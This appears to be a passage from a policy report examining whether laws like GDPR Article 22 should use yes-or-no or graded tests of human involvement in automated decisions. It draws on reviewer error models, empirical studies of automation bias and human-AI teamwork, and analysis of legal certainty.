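Even with levels of impact, a department still has to describe what its software contributes. Palmiotto proposes supplementing the legal category of an automated decision with a taxonomy of the ways automation enters decision-making. The taxonomy is meant to show which fundamental rights are at stake and which sector-specific laws apply. It would work alongside the GDPR and the AI Act.

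The British visa tool that the Home Office suspended in 2020 shows why this might help. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and applicants at a higher level faced more scrutiny. The Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been true, but it did not answer the charge of discrimination, because officials who look harder at applicants of one nationality can find more reasons to refuse them, even if they consider each file conscientiously. The right not to suffer discrimination is therefore at stake from the sorting stage onwards. Canada's directive would probably have covered such a tool, since it includes systems that classify clients for an officer.

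Palmiotto also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021. There too, software assessed risk but did not make the final decision. Thousands of families went into debt after the assessments led to accusations against them, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

Other systems automate only favourable decisions. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's scheme for travellers who do not need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks produce no hit. If there is a hit, national officials examine the application and decide. In Norway, software can approve some family immigration and citizenship applications, and caseworkers handle the rest. In the EU's Visa Information System, by contrast, every application goes to a caseworker, although automated checks may have assessed the applicant's risk.

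Article 22 fits these arrangements poorly, because it most clearly covers the people whose applications succeed. Palmiotto concludes that the article covers favourable decisions as well as harmful ones because, unlike the EU's parallel law for the police, it does not limit legal effects to "adverse" ones. A traveller whom ETIAS approves automatically has therefore received a solely automated decision. An official's refusal after a hit generally does not count as one, provided that the official really considered the case, even though the software singled out the application. The refused traveller might argue that the hit played a "determining role", as the score did in SCHUFA, but Palmiotto expects that idea to be harder to apply in less clear cases.

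A taxonomy could direct attention to the hit itself and the rights it affects, but an official's duties would still have to come from fundamental rights and from laws on visas, asylum or benefits, and those may be vague or weak. Classification also requires facts that public bodies often withhold. The public did not learn of the British tool until 2020, five years after the Home Office began using it, and its full details remain unknown. Palmiotto's argument is therefore strongest in showing what yes-or-no tests miss, and it leaves lawmakers to decide how protection should vary.

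### Three designs for a graded rule

Lawmakers could use a **pure scale**, with no threshold at which protection starts or stops. Suppose a law scored human involvement from 0 to 1 and required a lender to have someone re-examine a share of its refusals equal to 1 minus the score. Version A would score 0, so the lender would re-examine all 1,000 refusals. Version D would score 0.9, so it would re-examine 100. In version C, the 850 unread files would score 0 and the 150 carefully read files 0.9, so it would re-examine 850 plus 15, or 865. In version B, it would re-examine 900 if the clerk's involvement scored 0.1, but 800 if it scored 0.2. The law would need a reason to choose one of those scores over the other, because the choice would determine whether version B required more re-examination than version C.

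This design is even harder because the forms of involvement differ in kind. The law would have to measure an approval, a veto and a later audit on a single scale, and do so for reviewers with different amounts of authority, training and time. Neither Canada's directive nor the AI Act does this.

A **threshold followed by graded duties** applies a yes-or-no test first and then varies the duties for cases that meet it. Under the AI Act, for example, a system must count as high-risk before Article 14 requires oversight, which varies with risk, autonomy and context. Article 22 could similarly keep its present test of solely automated decisions but require more of version A than of version B. This would not help the applicants in version D, because their refusals would still not count as solely automated.

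The remaining design sets a minimum duty for all automated decisions and adds more duties as human involvement falls, from a simple notice in version D to a hearing and a fresh decision in version A. The French law of 1978 had a simple form of this, because its right to an explanation covered more decisions than its ban did. Canada's directive also adds duties to a common set, but it does so according to impact.

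Lawmakers could also combine impact with involvement. They might require only notice for a small loan that an officer has carefully considered, but an officer's approval before anyone loses a home. Such rules would distinguish version B from version D, which the Canadian questionnaire largely does not, and a small loan from the loss of a home, which a scale of involvement alone would not. But every system would need two assessments, each with its own boundaries.

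Even a minimum duty needs a limit on which systems it covers. Canada's guide has to exclude spam filters and programs that calculate costs from published prices, although a mistake about coverage usually matters less there than under Article 22, because the basic duties are lighter. Instead of numbering the steps above the minimum, a law could name the arrangements it recognises, such as approval of each decision, a veto before it takes effect, or review afterwards. It would then need a standard of authority, competence and time for each arrangement. Otherwise, because version B's clerk has to click to approve each decision, the lender would have lighter duties with that clerk than with an expert monitor who has a veto.

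## Whether more human involvement means better protection

Article 22 and a graded scale would both place lighter duties on the lender in version D than in version A, because in version D an officer reads every file. Both kinds of rule assume that the officer protects applicants, and a graded scale also assumes that more involvement protects them more.

### A model of review

Suppose that software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

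*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

This adds the errors that the reviewer missed to the errors that the reviewer introduced.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct decisions. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 30 and introduces 19, so the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 3.9 per cent. If the software makes only 20 errors, the reviewer corrects 12 but introduces almost 20, so the rate rises from 2 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but better software leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *d*), where *e* is the software's error rate, *w* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *d* is the share of errors the reviewer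 corrects. For this reviewer, the threshold is about 3.2 per cent.

A more cautious colleague might step in only when a mistake is obvious, correcting 10 per cent of errors and wrongly overturning 0.1 per cent of correct decisions. The table compares the two per 1,000 decisions.

| Errors before review | Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
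| 50 | Active | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | Cautious | 5 | 1 | 46 |
| 20 | Active | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 | Cautious | 2 | 1 | 19 |

The active reviewer does better with the weaker software and worse with the stronger software, so more involvement does not always mean fewer errors. The effect also depends on the kind of involvement a lender adds. Giving an officer twenty minutes per file instead of ten may raise *d* and lower *w*, which helps however good the software is. Giving the officer wider discretion may raise both, and then whether it helps depends on *e*.

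The model counts all errors equally, which suits a lender better than an applicant. The officer in version D reviews only refusals. If 20 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, the active reviewer gives loans to 12 people who should have had them and to about 20 who should not. This makes the decisions less accurate overall, but nobody who deserved a loan loses one. Reviewing only unfavourable decisions can therefore protect people even when it adds errors, although a loan may also hurt a borrower who cannot repay it.

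That protection disappears if the reviewer can also make a favourable result worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

### Deference, distrust and selective trust

Psychologists were studying automation bias by the 1990s. They distinguished people who fail to act because a system gave no alert from people who follow a system's advice despite evidence against it. Training reduced the bias in some respects but did not remove it. Green also describes a London trial of live facial recognition in which police officers judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

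Other reviewers make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice even when they have evidence that it is more accurate than their own judgement. In the model, automation bias lowers *d* and algorithm aversion raises *w*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviews research on both. Time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias. In the paper's own study, which was more encouraging, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and they overrode many faulty scores.

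Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust advice selectively, in three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants in total. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the study found no automation bias. The second study confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever source the advice came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

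The third study, of civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

An average error rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose software makes errors in 5 per cent of cases for two groups of applicants, and a reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct decisions in both. If the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the errors in one group and 30 per cent in the other, the review creates a difference between the groups, because the error rate falls to 3.9 per cent for the first and rises to 5.4 per cent for the second.

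### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Laws often rely on a human reviewer to stop software from discriminating. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this, using 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the design.

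The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received borrowed money that tripled and chose how much to pay back. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers used the results to train simple prediction models. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left those two inputs out.

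Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no software, another had the fair version, and the third had the generic version. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Without software, they had tended to favour women. With the generic version, they were biased against women, while the fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally in all groups. In later interviews, some participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

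A summary of the study by the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim, because even an explicit warning did not protect applicants. The second claim depends on what human oversight is compared with. The professionals discriminated more than they would have without the generic software, but probably less than the software would have by itself, because they did not follow it very closely. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. For a law on whether to add a person to an automated process, the relevant comparison is with software alone, but the experiment had no group in which the software decided.

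The low rate of agreement also cost most participants money, since they would have earned significantly more by following either version every time. An employer that wanted both accuracy and equal treatment would have done better to remove gender and nationality from the software than to ask its staff to watch for their effects.

### When a person improves on the software

Single experiments give conflicting answers partly because they test different people, tasks and systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

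They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a loan officer does.

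The overall average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. This fits the model, in which a reviewer helps if the software makes many errors that the reviewer can recognise, and does harm if it makes few.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how much depends on the reviewer. The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool.

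| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, errors fell from 27 to 10 in every 100 cases, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63 per cent. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people must have replaced at least four of the AI's 73 correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Authority and time would not make up for a reviewer's lack of that skill.

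On average, neither explanations of the AI's output nor information about its confidence level made a significant difference. This is a problem for laws that rely on explanations to make reviewers effective. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis revised in August 2026. Participants learned whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 studies in the original analysis. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and had no way of learning when the AI was reliable.

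Results tended to be better in the studies with feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations, people and the system together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. No study gave feedback to some participants and not others, so other differences between the studies may explain these results, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

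Their explanation suggests that long experience may teach the officer in version D little about when the score is wrong. An officer who approves a loan eventually finds out whether the customer repays it, but one who confirms a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The officer in version D handles only refusals, and so gets feedback only on the few that he or she overturns, perhaps years later.

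All this evidence concerns older systems, since even the revised re-analysis uses experiments published up to mid-2023. Current AI models are much more capable, so the measured effects may not apply to them. Whether a reviewer is strong or weak probably still matters, but as software improves, there are more tasks where a reviewer can do harm.

Better software can reduce errors overall even when human review makes its decisions worse. In the model, when the software's error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the active reviewer goes from reducing errors to adding them, but the error rate after review still falls from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humanwashing*, based on the 2024 results, that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but those results compare the human-AI combination with the AI alone.

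### Software that is expected to outperform people

The European authorities' guidelines on the GDPR call for meaningful input from a person. In *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) argue that this creates a legal problem when an organisation uses software because it expects the software to outperform its staff. A person who routinely disagrees with the software will do so arbitrarily at best and harmfully at worst, so the sensible course is to agree, but then the person adds nothing. Veale and colleagues conclude that such systems must always count as solely automated.

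The model supports the middle of this argument. With software that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the active reviewer overturns about 32 decisions in 1,000, and only 12 of those changes are right, so leaving every decision alone would result in fewer errors. At a 5 per cent error rate, the same reviewer makes 49 changes, of which 30 are right.

Their conclusion is too broad, because software can be better on average without being better in every case. A loan officer who predicts repayment less accurately than the software may still telephone an applicant, hear about a long hospital stay and correctly overturn the refusal. The value of human review depends on whether the reviewer has information or skills that the software lacks. If both use the same data and the software uses it better, Veale and colleagues are right that the reviewer has little room for meaningful input. They themselves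 want designers to build systems in which people can add to the machine's results.

The same difficulty arises when an applicant requests human intervention. An appeal officer who reruns the score and reads the same file is in no better position than the first reviewer, but if the applicant brings new facts, the officer has something to decide.

Article 22 may thus give a lender with very accurate software a reason to keep a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate. Suppose the active reviewer checks both approvals and refusals. The review raises the lender's error rate from 2 to 2.8 per cent but keeps its decisions outside the article. Without the reviewer, the lender would make fewer mistakes but would need an exception and have to provide the safeguards. A graded scale would create a similar incentive if the lender's duties became lighter as human involvement increased.

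### Green's case for justifying the system first

Green concludes more broadly that policies on human oversight of government algorithms rest on the assumption that people can do a job that research suggests they mostly cannot. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement when software produces a particular output, which counts as human involvement in this report. He examined 41 laws, official guidance documents and other policies, and found three approaches that he thinks all rest on this assumption. Twenty policies restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" involvement.

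He also argues that such rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. A public body can promote software as more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that the staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when people objected. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

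Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a case about a computer's estimate of the risk that an offender would be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the estimate as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and is useless if it changes none. The court relied on judges' discretion without deciding whether the software was good enough to influence them.

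Responsibility can also shift to the wrong person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but the police leadership had chosen to give them the system.

Green would instead require a public body to justify a system before using it, in two stages. The body would first publish a written case for the software. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was. For the rest, the answer would depend on how far the software could be trusted and how much individual judgement the decision required:

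- **Trustworthy software, little need for judgement.** Software could make most or all of the decisions.
- **Untrustworthy software, great need for judgement.** People would decide without it.
- **Other combinations.** People would decide alone unless tests showed that the software improved their decisions.

Those tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory, then move to the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the body would monitor how staff responded to the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written case before staff could start using the system. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

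The proposal has the advantage of replacing an assumption with a measurement. A public body would have to estimate the model's *e*, *d* and *w* before relying on a reviewer. The estimates would favour the cautious reviewer in some offices, the active one in others, and sometimes no reviewer at all.

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to establish. He gives telling examples but does not compare public bodies that had to involve a person with similar bodies that did not, so it remains uncertain how often such rules lead public bodies to adopt bad software. His doubts about reviewers are also too general, because the 2024 analysis found clear gains where people were better at the task than the AI. His second stage does not suit a private lender, which has no council to approve its plans, although a regulator could still ask for test results.

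### What error rates leave out

Some reasons for involving a person, such as Bygrave's argument from dignity, do not depend on accuracy. Despite his criticism, Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances call for human judgement. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

For some decisions, *e* has no clear meaning. A lender can eventually check whether a borrower repaid, but nobody can look up the correct length of a prison sentence or how lenient to be with a parent who missed an appointment. Experiments that score people against known answers can't cover such decisions.

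The right to be heard can improve accuracy, since an applicant who explains a missed payment may help an officer catch an error. But people can also value the chance to put their case even when it does not change the result. Accountability also matters apart from accuracy, because somebody should be able to explain a refusal and answer for it even if the refusal was right.

These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not justify every kind of involvement. The clerk in version B offers neither a hearing nor real accountability. The officer in version D may spend twenty minutes on a file without speaking to the applicant. That may improve accuracy, but it does not give the applicant a hearing. A five-minute telephone call might, but ten more minutes of reading would not. The Detroit arrest also shows that accountability is not always a reason to prefer the person closest to the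 decision.

A hearing could also come after the decision. Suppose that 20 of the lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong, that half of those 20 applicants appeal, and that an appeal officer corrects the error in 60 per cent of those appeals. Six people get their loans, compared with 12 if the active reviewer checks every refusal. The appeal officer reads far fewer files and hears from every applicant who appeals. But Green points out that a correction may come only after the decision has caused harm.

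So a law may have reason to require a person even where review adds errors, provided that the person does something valuable that software cannot. The active reviewer adds about eight errors per 1,000 decisions to the 2 per cent system if the reviewer can change results in both directions. That increase may be acceptable when a court decides whether to send someone to prison. It is much harder to defend when an office calculates a benefit from fixed rules and the person affected can easily get a mistake corrected.

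## Which kind of rule gives more legal certainty

When lawmakers have good reasons to involve a person, they still need a rule that organisations can follow and applicants can rely on. Under the principle of legal certainty, people must be able to foresee how the law applies to what they do. That principle gives supporters of a yes-or-no test a simple argument:

1. People must be able to foresee which duties apply.
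2. A single line is easier to foresee than a scale.
3. The gain in certainty outweighs the harm in cases that fall on the wrong side of the line.

If all three premises are true, lawmakers should prefer a yes-or-no test to a graded scale.

### Who has to foresee the duties

Lenders and applicants need to foresee different things. A lender designs its process before the first application arrives, so it needs to know whether a ten-second check is enough or whether it must hire officers. A British lender that is unsure can usually provide the safeguards anyway, without settling whether its process meets the threshold. An EU lender can't do this, because it would also need an exception. Doubt about the word "meaningful" is therefore a bigger problem for lenders in the EU.

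An applicant who receives a refusal letter does not know how the lender reached its decision. If the law drew a clear line at five minutes of reading per file, the lender could plan around it, but the applicant would still have to ask how long the officer had spent and trust the answer. Applicants could more easily foresee a duty to explain every refusal in which software played a part, because that duty does not depend on what the officer did. So the first premise supports a low threshold, or a minimum duty for all automated decisions, at least as well as it supports a test like Article 22's.

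### One line and a precise line

The second premise runs together two features of a rule: how many lines it has, and how precisely it draws them.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow wrote the standard account of precision in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow says lawmakers adopt a rule when they settle the law's content in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. They adopt a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, when they leave a court to settle the content after people have acted. Rules take more effort to write but less to follow, since drivers do not have to predict what a judge will find excessive. Rules are therefore worth the effort when the same question comes up often, while standards suit rare and varied situations. Kaplow treated complexity separately, because a precise rule can still have many parts.

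*Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), by the law professor Adam Kolber, examines a different feature of rules, which is how much legal consequences change when the facts change a little. In a smooth law, a small change in the facts produces a small change in the consequences, while in a bumpy law it sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes makes none. For example, someone who was slightly careless may owe millions in damages, while someone only a little more careful owes nothing. Kolber argued that many of these jumps are hard to justify and that lawmakers could often smooth them out. Article 22 is bumpy because the lender's duties stay the same as its reviewers take more care, until the review becomes meaningful and all the safeguards stop applying at once.

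Kaplow's distinction concerns precision and Kolber's concerns gradation, so they can be combined in a table.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes or no** | "Any person looked" | "Meaningful involvement" |
| **Graded** | A scored questionnaire | "Proportionate oversight" |

If the test is whether any person looked at the decision, the lender in version B knows that the safeguards do not apply, because its clerk looks at every refusal. The British test for the intelligence services, which depends only on whether somebody had an opportunity to influence the decision, is almost as easy to apply. If the test is "meaningful involvement", the same lender has to predict whether a regulator would consider the clerk's ten-second look meaningful.

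A Canadian department can add up its points on the government's questionnaire before it uses a system. Some answers require judgement, but the department knows that 50 per cent means level II and 51 per cent means level III. A lender told to provide "proportionate" oversight, as under Article 14 of the AI Act, has no such figures.

In both rows of the table, precision adds more certainty than having a single line does. Under either kind of precise rule, an organisation can work out its duties in advance. Among vague rules, the yes-or-no test has an advantage, because a lender has to make only one uncertain judgement, and once the answer is clear, the exact degree of human involvement does not affect its duties. The argument from certainty is strongest for a precise test like "any person looked". Article 22 and its British replacement are vague, more like a ban on excessive speed than a speed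 limit, so their supporters cannot claim the same certainty for them.

### More borders, with less at stake on each

A graded scale has more thresholds than a yes-or-no test, so a lender can be unsure of its duties at more points, but those duties change less at each threshold.

Suppose the full set of safeguards costs a lender £90,000 a year. Lawyers can place the lender's practice on a scale of human involvement from 0 to 1, but only to within 0.1 either way. If the law has a single line at 0.5, lenders between 0.4 and 0.6 cannot be sure of their duties. If lenders are spread evenly along the scale, 20 per cent of them are unsure, and each has £90,000 a year in doubt. If the law instead has lines at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each of which removes a third of the duties, 60 per cent of lenders are unsure, but each has only £30,000 a year in doubt. The table also shows the results if clearer wording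 halves the lawyers' margin of error.

| Rule | Margin of error | Lenders in doubt | In doubt for each | Average across all lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.1 | 20% | £90,000 | £18,000 |
| Three lines | 0.1 | 60% | £30,000 | £18,000 |
| One line | 0.05 | 10% | £90,000 | £9,000 |
| Three lines | 0.05 | 30% | £30,000 | £9,000 |

On these assumptions, the number of lines makes no difference to the average amount in doubt, while greater precision halves it under either law.

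The assumptions leave out some advantages of a single line. A legal opinion may cost £5,000 whether £90,000 or £30,000 is at stake, so a law with three lines could produce 60 such bills among 100 lenders instead of 20. With three lines, courts also have fewer chances to clarify each one. Twelve judgments might settle most of the common disputes about a single line, but divided among three lines they leave only four for each, which might not be enough.

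Other considerations favour the scale. A cautious lender that is unsure which step it is on can accept the duties of the stricter one, which costs at most £30,000 a year under the law with three lines and £90,000 under the law with one. A single line also leaves more cases in doubt when many systems are close to it. It is likely to fall in the middle of the range, and Palmiotto found that many public systems assist officials without replacing them, which puts them there. If nearly all lenders resembled version A or version D, a line between them would leave few in doubt.

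### Evidence of uncertainty in Britain

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment published alongside its draft guidance, cites the ICO's own survey of organisations that handle personal data. About half of those making solely automated decisions in 2024 named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge. The new British test had not yet come into force, so their answers concern the old Article 22.

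Two other figures are weaker evidence. According to the assessment, 34 per cent of larger firms called regulatory compliance one of the top barriers to adoption, and 37 per cent of business leaders had no plans to bring AI into their workplaces, largely because the rules were unclear. The first figure comes from a survey by a technology supplier and the second from a news article. Both cover AI in general, including many uses that involve no decisions about people. A firm may also call compliance a barrier because it dislikes the cost, even if it understands the law.

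The problem also shows in the figures on how many organisations the law covers. The ICO defines automated decision-making as decisions without meaningful human involvement. It reports that 55 per cent of AI applications in British financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but that only 2 per cent of these uses were fully autonomous. The rest would meet the ICO's definition only if the people involved made no meaningful contribution, so the firms were probably using the term differently from the ICO. Only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digitised personal data reported any automated decision-making, and the ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". Some of them may be right, but others may have a reviewer like the clerk in version B.

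Organisations' accounts of their own checking do not show which kind of rule gives more legal certainty. Among businesses using AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output and 67 per cent reported "significant" checking, but a lender could call either a ten-second or a twenty-minute review significant.

The ICO also lists £4.7 million a year in saved legal fees as a benefit of clearer guidance, although it says in a footnote that the saving comes from the Act itself. Divided among the 44,000 businesses that the ICO estimates make solely automated decisions, the saving would be about £107 each, slightly less than the £111 it expects each organisation to spend on reading the guidance. Either legal doubt costs most businesses little in lawyers' fees, or it mainly harms them by leading them to abandon projects, which the estimate leaves out. The ICO acknowledges that it lacks robust and specific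 evidence and asked for more during the consultation.

Given these figures, many organisations probably find a yes-or-no test unclear. The figures do not show that a scale would be clearer, because none of them compares the two.

One of the ICO's four options was more detailed guidance that set out the stages of automation and specified which of them had meaningful human involvement. This would have kept the yes-or-no test but made it more precise. The ICO rated the option green on strategic fit, public confidence, risk and impact, the same as the option it chose, but red on deliverability, where the chosen option was amber. However, the option also included a wide review of technical and organisational measures. The ICO attributed the red rating to the extra work of the review, possible new standards, longer timelines and the difficulty small organisations would have with technical recommendations.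 It gave no separate reason to think that describing the stages was impractical.

### What the Dutch respondents wanted defined

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for comments on its draft list of components of meaningful intervention. Its summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), covers comments from public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics. Several respondents wanted more legal interpretation of Article 22, with practical examples and clear definitions. They singled out the terms "decision" and "significantly affects", which the draft had not concentrated on.

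A graded scale would not remove those doubts. If a law required notice for every automated decision and a hearing for those with the least human involvement, a lender would still need to know whether a credit score was a decision or a step towards one. To exclude decisions such as film recommendations, lawmakers would also need to define which effects bring a decision within the law. Much of the uncertainty about Article 22 therefore does not depend on whether the law uses a single line or a scale.

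Some respondents argued that nobody can meaningfully review the output of an algorithm whose data and methods people cannot understand, as with some machine learning systems. Others thought that people should take part earlier instead of reviewing a finished decision from the software. If a regulator accepted the first view and the scoring program was complex enough, the officer in version D might not be meaningfully involved even after twenty minutes of review. A case that looks clear from the time spent can therefore become doubtful when another factor is considered.

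The summary does not give the number of respondents who held each view, and people who answer a consultation are more likely than others to have a problem with the rules. It is still useful evidence of what organisations find unclear, because the respondents were commenting on a detailed draft. Several also asked about the document's legal status, which matters because a long list of components helps a lender less if the lender does not know whether a court will follow it.

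### Clear cases, guidance and rulings

A defender of the present test can reply that "meaningful" is vague only for intermediate cases. Version A, where the software refuses alone, and version D, where a competent officer reads every file, are easy to classify without legal advice. The same is true of many legal terms. Courts apply "reasonable" every day, and most people meet that standard without reading the judgments.

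This reply is correct, but its force depends on how many organisations fall between the clear cases. Clear cases can also become less clear, as version D did after the SCHUFA judgment for lenders that buy their scores from an agency.

The other reply is that guidance and court rulings accumulate. Kaplow made a similar point about standards. Once a court has decided that a certain speed is excessive, later drivers can treat the decision much like a rule. After the Amsterdam rulings, a company that deactivates drivers knows that it should record what its reviewers do, and that interviewing the driver first may help its case. Rulings would make a graded scale clearer too, but they might be spread over more borders between grades, as in the example of the twelve judgments.

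However, rulings on human involvement are harder to reuse than a ruling on speed. The Amsterdam court considered the qualifications, instructions and records of one team in Krakow. A bank with better records but shorter reviews cannot easily tell whether it would win. Regulators can fill such gaps sooner than courts because they do not have to wait for somebody to sue, but courts may disagree with them. The ICO describes its update as an interim solution until it develops a statutory code of practice, so a British organisation that adapts to the guidance now may have to check its process again.

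### A minister's power to define "meaningful"

British lawmakers added a faster way to make the test precise. Article 22D of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets the Secretary of State decide by regulation whether particular kinds of cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A regulation might provide that confirming refusals in bulk never counts as meaningful involvement. The 850 applicants in version C would then have the safeguards without any argument about whether to look at each refusal or the whole month's work. In Kaplow's terms, the minister would have replaced part of a standard with a rule.

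A minister could also use the same power in the opposite direction, by providing that a trained employee's confirmation always counts as meaningful human involvement. The 1,000 applicants in version B would then lose their right to contest the result. Article 22D protects the safeguards better than it protects the threshold. The minister can add safeguards, set further requirements for the existing ones or rule out measures that fall short, but cannot use these regulations to amend the list in Article 22C. However, declaring that a refusal has already had a human review would have much the same effect as removing the applicant's right to one.

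Parliament has some control, because both Houses must approve the regulations. But the Houses normally have to accept or reject a draft as a whole, so a member who supported nine of its ten cases could not amend the tenth.

The regulations could still leave the law uncertain. A later minister could reverse them, with Parliament's approval, more quickly than Parliament could pass a new Act. A lender that had hired two officers to comply with one set might find that the next required only one, or three. The regulations would also settle only the cases they described. For a new kind of software or review, organisations would have to return to the general test, and they might also have to argue about whether their case resembled one on the list.

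These objections don't make the power a bad idea. Kaplow's analysis favours settling the common cases in advance, because thousands of businesses face much the same question. The objections would be weaker if the minister could describe only cases in which involvement was *not* meaningful, since regulations could then clarify the protection without reducing it. But precise descriptions may also help organisations do the minimum, which is a problem with any detailed rule about reviewers.

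### Cases on the wrong side of the line

The third premise is about how the gain in certainty compares with the harm to people a test misclassifies. Both can be large when the test is precise but crude. If the safeguards applied only when nobody had looked at a file, the lender in version B would be completely certain of its legal position, but none of its 1,000 refused applicants would have the safeguards, even though nobody had really considered their files.

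A five-minute threshold would do better, but it would still treat people with almost identical experiences differently. Suppose an officer spends four and a half minutes on each of 100 files and five and a half on each of another 100. The first group would get every safeguard and the second would get none because of a one-minute difference. Under a graded scale, the second group might lose only the right to a hearing and keep the right to an explanation.

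Kaplow's distinction between precision and complexity suggests a partial remedy. Lawmakers could set several precise conditions, such as training, written authority to change the result, a minimum review time and access to the applicant's own statement. California's three requirements for a reviewer move in this direction, though their terms are not very precise. A rule with more conditions would misclassify fewer people, but it would be longer and take more work to write and learn.

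The trade-off in the third premise is a weaker defence of a yes-or-no test when the test is vague. Under the present wording of Article 22, an applicant can still lose every safeguard because of a small difference in how the lender reviewed the file, but neither of them can be sure in advance which differences will have this effect. The best defence of "meaningful" is therefore that it lets a regulator look past a reviewer's title or the number of minutes spent and ask whether the person really considered the case. This flexibility is a good reason to keep some vagueness in the test, but it does not provide legal certainty.

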